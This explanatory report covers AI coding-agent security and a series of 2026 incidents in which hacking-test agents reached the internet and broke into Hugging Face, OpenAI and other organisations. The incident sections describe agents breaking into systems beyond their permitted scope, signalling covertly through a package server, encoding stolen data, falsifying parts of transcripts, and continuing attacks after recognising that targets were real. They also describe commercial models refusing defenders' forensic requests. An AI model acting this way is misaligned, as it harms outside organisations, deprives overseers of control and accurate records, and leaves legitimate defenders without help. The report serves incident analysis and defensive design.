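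Many agents ask the developer to approve risky commands. Suppose an agent asks 100 times a day and one request in 20,000 is malicious. The developer would approve harmless requests for about 200 working days before meeting an attack, and few people would still be reading carefully by then. A sandbox can reduce the number of requests, since the agent needs approval only to reach something outside it. Even a careful developer may approve a malicious command. A request to install a package looks routine, and neither the developer nor the model sees what the package will do during installation.

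An allowlist also reduces the number of questions, because it names the commands, websites or packages that an agent may use without asking. Its protection depends on what the listed items can do. Allowing a package installer may let the agent run any code in a package, and allowing access to GitHub lets malware upload stolen data there, as the Trivy malware was designed to do. A list of approved packages is a stronger defence against invented package names, because a name that nobody has reviewed will not be on it, but somebody has to maintain the list and developers have to wait for additions. Checking only that a package exists is much weaker, because an attacker can register the invented name.

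Marketplaces can check plugins before offering them. In March 2026, the Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads* (2026) announced checks for misleading names, exposed credentials and known malicious patterns, with suspicious uploads held for review. A check for misleading names would not have caught the tampered Claude Code extension, which used the real name in Anthropic's own listing. Review before publication would not have stopped Plugin4Shell either, because the attacker substituted the code afterwards.

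Plugins can also do harm through plain-language instructions, which a scanner for malicious code may miss. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises an August 2026 test in which Yang and colleagues tried 2,826 malicious skill files on two coding agents. The attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and between 72% and 74% on Qwen Code. Other agents may resist better. The day after Yang and colleagues submitted their paper, OpenAI, Microsoft and three other companies published a common plugin format, which will save developers work but may also let one malicious plugin reach several agents.

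### What monitoring can distinguish

Many companies install software on developers' machines that records which programs start, which files they change and which network addresses they contact. A coding agent normally runs under the developer's own account, so the operating system gives it the same rights as the developer. Because the software records which program started which, its records often show that the agent started a command, but they don't show why. If an agent installs a package, the record may look the same whether the developer asked for it, a stranger requested it in a bug report or the model made up the name.

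Some actions are suspicious whatever the reason for them. CraftedSignal lists a detection rule for AI tools that connect to unusual web domains. Sharma argues that a monitor should take only seconds to catch a coding extension that adds SSH keys, because the extension has little reason to add them. Narrow rules also keep false alarms manageable. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 developers whose agents each run 500 commands a day, a broad rule that flagged 0.1% of commands would raise 500 alarms daily. A rule that covered only changes to the list of SSH login keys might raise two. But an attacker who knew about the narrow rule could steal credentials without changing that list.

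The Cline release would have been difficult to spot on any single machine, because the logs would have shown npm installing OpenClaw, a legitimate program that many developers had chosen to install themselves. Even across many machines, Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations.

To find out why an agent ran a command, an investigator needs the agent's log, including the user's request and the text the agent read. The log might show, for example, that the name of a package the agent installed first appeared in an issue filed by a stranger. The company should store a copy of the log where the agent cannot change it, because an attacker who controls the agent may be able to edit files on the developer's machine. These logs can contain private code and credentials, so they also need protection.

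If companies give each agent its own account and credentials, staff can distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's in the records and cut off the agent's access without locking the developer out. They would still need the log to tell whether an action was requested or injected, because the agent would use the same account for both.

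## Test environments that reached the outside world: the incidents disclosed in July 2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents taking tests of their hacking ability had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. No person had ordered these break-ins, unlike the attacks on LiteLLM and Cline, which outsiders chose to carry out.

### Why developers test without safeguards

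Developers measure a model's hacking ability before release to decide which safeguards it needs. If a classifier blocked the model's work during the test, a low score could mean either that the model was bad at hacking or that the classifier had stopped it. Somebody might later get past the classifier and use the model's full ability. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore run these tests without the classifiers that protect their public products.

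ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face intrusion, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a known weakness in a program, which the agent has to exploit to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. Anthropic's tests included looser exercises, in which the agent could use any method to find a flag on another machine in a fictional network.

An agent with such instructions and no safeguards can do serious damage if it reaches a real machine, so the developer has to rely on isolation. Complete isolation is inconvenient because agents often need to install software for a task. OpenAI's test machines had no direct internet connection, but they could get packages from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory, which fetched them from public registries. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that server.

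### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the break-in to the system that processes datasets. A malicious dataset made the software that loaded it run code on one of the company's servers, as an unsafe model file can. The agents then collected credentials and used them to enter several internal clusters, the groups of machines that run the company's services.

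The first credentials leaked at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. The agents eventually ran code on 41 servers. They went from running commands on one server to high-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours. One stolen credential helped them because it belonged to an account mistakenly configured with administrator rights in several clusters, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

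Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, apparently related to ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), wrote for the training organisation SANS in July that, according to Hugging Face, the agents took no user data. However, OpenAI later reported that the agents had downloaded a private CyberGym file from a user's account, as well as four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

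An attacker who could change Hugging Face's software might have reached many of its users, and the agents did obtain permission to change source code. According to OpenAI, the agents proposed a change to a private repository and got the build pipeline to run a program, but nobody merged the change. noze's account of Hugging Face's review mentions no unauthorised changes, possibly because the agents' branch had been deleted. According to both accounts, nothing reached the published software.

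Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through the package server and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Under either explanation, a defender watching for theft of money or customer records would have been watching for the wrong thing.

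### An alarm over a weekend

Monitoring tools produce many alerts about harmless events, so Hugging Face uses a language model to try to pick out the alerts about real threats. Its system then looks for connections between those alerts. Hugging Face says these connections revealed the intrusion.

Signs that are weak evidence separately can be strong evidence together, as with the linked accounts in the distillation campaigns. The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem lists signs suited to being combined this way, including many parallel actions, repeated actions and routes through a network that a person would be unlikely to take.

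The alarm still came late. Lee writes that each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for escalation. According to noze, several monitoring tools picked up signals, but the system did not raise their severity or connect them during the attack. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says instead that the AI system connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team.

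The agents took their last recorded action at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, almost 58 hours after the first credentials leaked. By then the security team had cut the agents' network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Lee also recommends planting fake credentials and systems. An agent can't easily tell them from real ones, and employees have no reason to use them, so an alarm from one is much more likely to be real than an alarm about unusual network traffic.

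### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face then had to find out what the agents had done and which credentials they had taken. The attack log held more than 17,000 events, and the company later put the total at about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face gave the log to analysis agents, which rebuilt the timeline, listed the affected credentials and separated real damage from false trails. The company says this took hours instead of days.

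Investigators could not read some of the evidence at first because the attacking agents had encoded the data they sent out. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the data. A company that replaced only the credentials found in the simple search could have left many stolen ones working.

Other evidence was misleading. Lee describes logs full of the agents' own commentary, along with test code that investigators could not distinguish from rootkits, malware that hides deep inside a system. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, which was expensive but meant the company did not have to decide whether each suspicious file was malware.

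### Commercial models refused to analyse the attack

Hugging Face had first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which had to contain large amounts of attack material, including real commands and malicious code. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

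The investigators triggered the safeguards while doing legitimate work, like the penetration testers whose accounts resemble those of attackers. The text they sent contained an attack, and the safeguards could not reliably check why they had sent it.

The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and ran it on their own machines. This also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside their company.

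CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI, when asked whether safeguards were hindering security work, pointed to its announcement that it had added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for defenders. Anthropic did not immediately comment. The announcement came five days after Hugging Face published the first results of its investigation, so the access came too late for the initial analysis. Such a programme helps in an emergency only if a company has joined beforehand or can join within hours.

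Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, argued for giving approved users more access instead of removing the safeguards. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and to test it before an incident.

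That advice is harder for other companies to follow. Tech Trenches points out that hosting models is Hugging Face's business, so it already had the hardware and engineers. A smaller company might have to arrange outside help in advance, and would then have to trust that helper with its logs.

### How OpenAI found the source

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model had carried it out. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected.

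On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts connected with its package server. The cause was a separate incident in which agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems. The agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring sensors, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI (2026) publicly identified its models as the source of the intrusion. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and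 an unreleased research model, which did most of the work.

OpenAI also found that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services as part of the same incident. They used two of the accounts to relay or store data and only read from the other two.

Under the US agencies' October guidance, the same events would be a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI. Each company had evidence that the other needed, and they put it together only after a second break-in set off an alarm.

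### Warning signs from May to July

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Its staff had seen related behaviour at least three times before the agents reached Hugging Face's internal systems.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the package server to exchange messages, and forbidden internet access | The information did not reach the leaders of incident response |
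| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | A failed package server to which agents had gained administrator access | Staff rebuilt the server, blocked the known flaw and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |

Agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The rebuild had removed one way of misusing the server, but the agents still had a reason to look for another.

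That reason came partly from the test, because no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be highly persistent, and its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. Removing impossible tasks, or stopping agents that had made no progress for a long time, might have prevented much of the trouble.

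The staff who handled the July failure treated it mainly as a security problem with one server. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of its incident response did not recognise the significance of the messages between agents. It says such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, so responding to it may require several specialist teams. A scanning alert is also easy to dismiss during a hacking test, because hacking involves scanning networks. Responders needed to check whether the agent was scanning the machines in its task or the network around them.

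### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day had found three incidents across six runs.

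All three incidents involved tests from Irregular, a company that builds such tests and helps run them. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, and neither company had noticed. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* on this point, because the models had not had to escape from anything.

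In the first incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of data from a live database. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but this did not make it stop.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions in the fictional company's files naming a PyPI package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI, much as an attacker might exploit a package name invented by a coding model. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automated checks removed it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them. The malware sent that company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get further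 into the company's systems.

In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real.

By 30 July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Claude had used simple methods such as guessing weak passwords. Even with a dedicated security team, Hugging Face needed more than two days to cut off a much larger and more conspicuous intrusion.

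### A fourth incident and a revised explanation

In August, while preparing records for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first review had left out. One showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. This brought the total to four incidents in seven runs, all in tests built by the same partner.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

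Even a single detector with a false alarm rate of one in a million would have raised about 481 false alarms across the 481 million transcripts, compared with only seven known runs. The first stage could have missed an incident with no recognisable web address or similar sign, and such an incident might remain undiscovered.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude regularly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. Its researchers later reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now concludes that its models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless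 about possible harm.

The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring because it continued the attack in most reruns. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These later tests were simulations, so the newer models were correct when they said that nothing was real, and the results may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

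The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* interprets the incidents as a problem with the supply of tests, because one partner built all four tests. That explains how the models reached the internet, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But the supply problem does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company.

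### An unknown flaw and an unchecked assumption

The two companies' isolation failed in different ways, and they discovered the failures differently.

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Way out | An unknown flaw in a trusted internal server | An open connection that both companies assumed was closed |
| First discovery | Hugging Face's live alerts | A review of stored transcripts |
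| Delay after the break-in | Just over two days for Hugging Face to cut access, nine days for OpenAI to find its part | About three months for the earliest incident in the first review, and seven for the January one |
| Whether the victim noticed | Hugging Face did | Neither of the two organisations reached by 30 July had |

Anthropic's failure was easier to prevent. Before each test, an engineer or a program could have tried to reach a public website from the test machine. Anthropic says careful checks like this, or live monitoring of the logs, would have exposed the problem sooner. It also thinks a prompt listing the permitted targets would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Such a prompt is a useful precaution, but developers should not depend on it when testing what an unfamiliar model can do.

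OpenAI could not have checked for an unknown flaw, but it could have put a separate control behind the package server in case the server failed, such as a firewall that allowed it to contact only the package registries. Even that might not have been enough, because agents can hide messages in traffic to a permitted site, as malware did with GitHub in the Trivy attack.

A company can repeat a log review when it learns what to look for, and Anthropic's review found incidents that no live alert had revealed. But log review happens too late to limit the damage. By the time Anthropic read the transcripts, the malicious package had been published and taken down, and the stolen credentials had been usable for weeks or months.

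### Changes to isolation and monitoring

Hugging Face blocked the two ways a dataset could run code, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model and removed the package server from its test environment. It now requires stronger isolation for risky tests, with two independent layers of network control, and is developing tools to let responders stop every test of a given type at once.

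Anthropic has strengthened its test environments and set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without safeguards. It has also given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. Axios reports that Meta disclosed a similar break-in during its own testing, and Anthropic mentions another that the UK AI Security Institute reported while testing Mythos 5.

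OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded monitoring of agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI's system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting serious misbehaviour. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the test. OpenAI says the system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, but the company made that judgement after studying the incident closely.

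Anthropic tested its new monitors on its own incidents. The monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Those that review written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led them to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

The record of an agent's actions can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the OpenAI tests had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, making a command appear different from the one that had run. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. A monitor is safer if it compares the agent's transcript with network and system logs that the agent cannot change.
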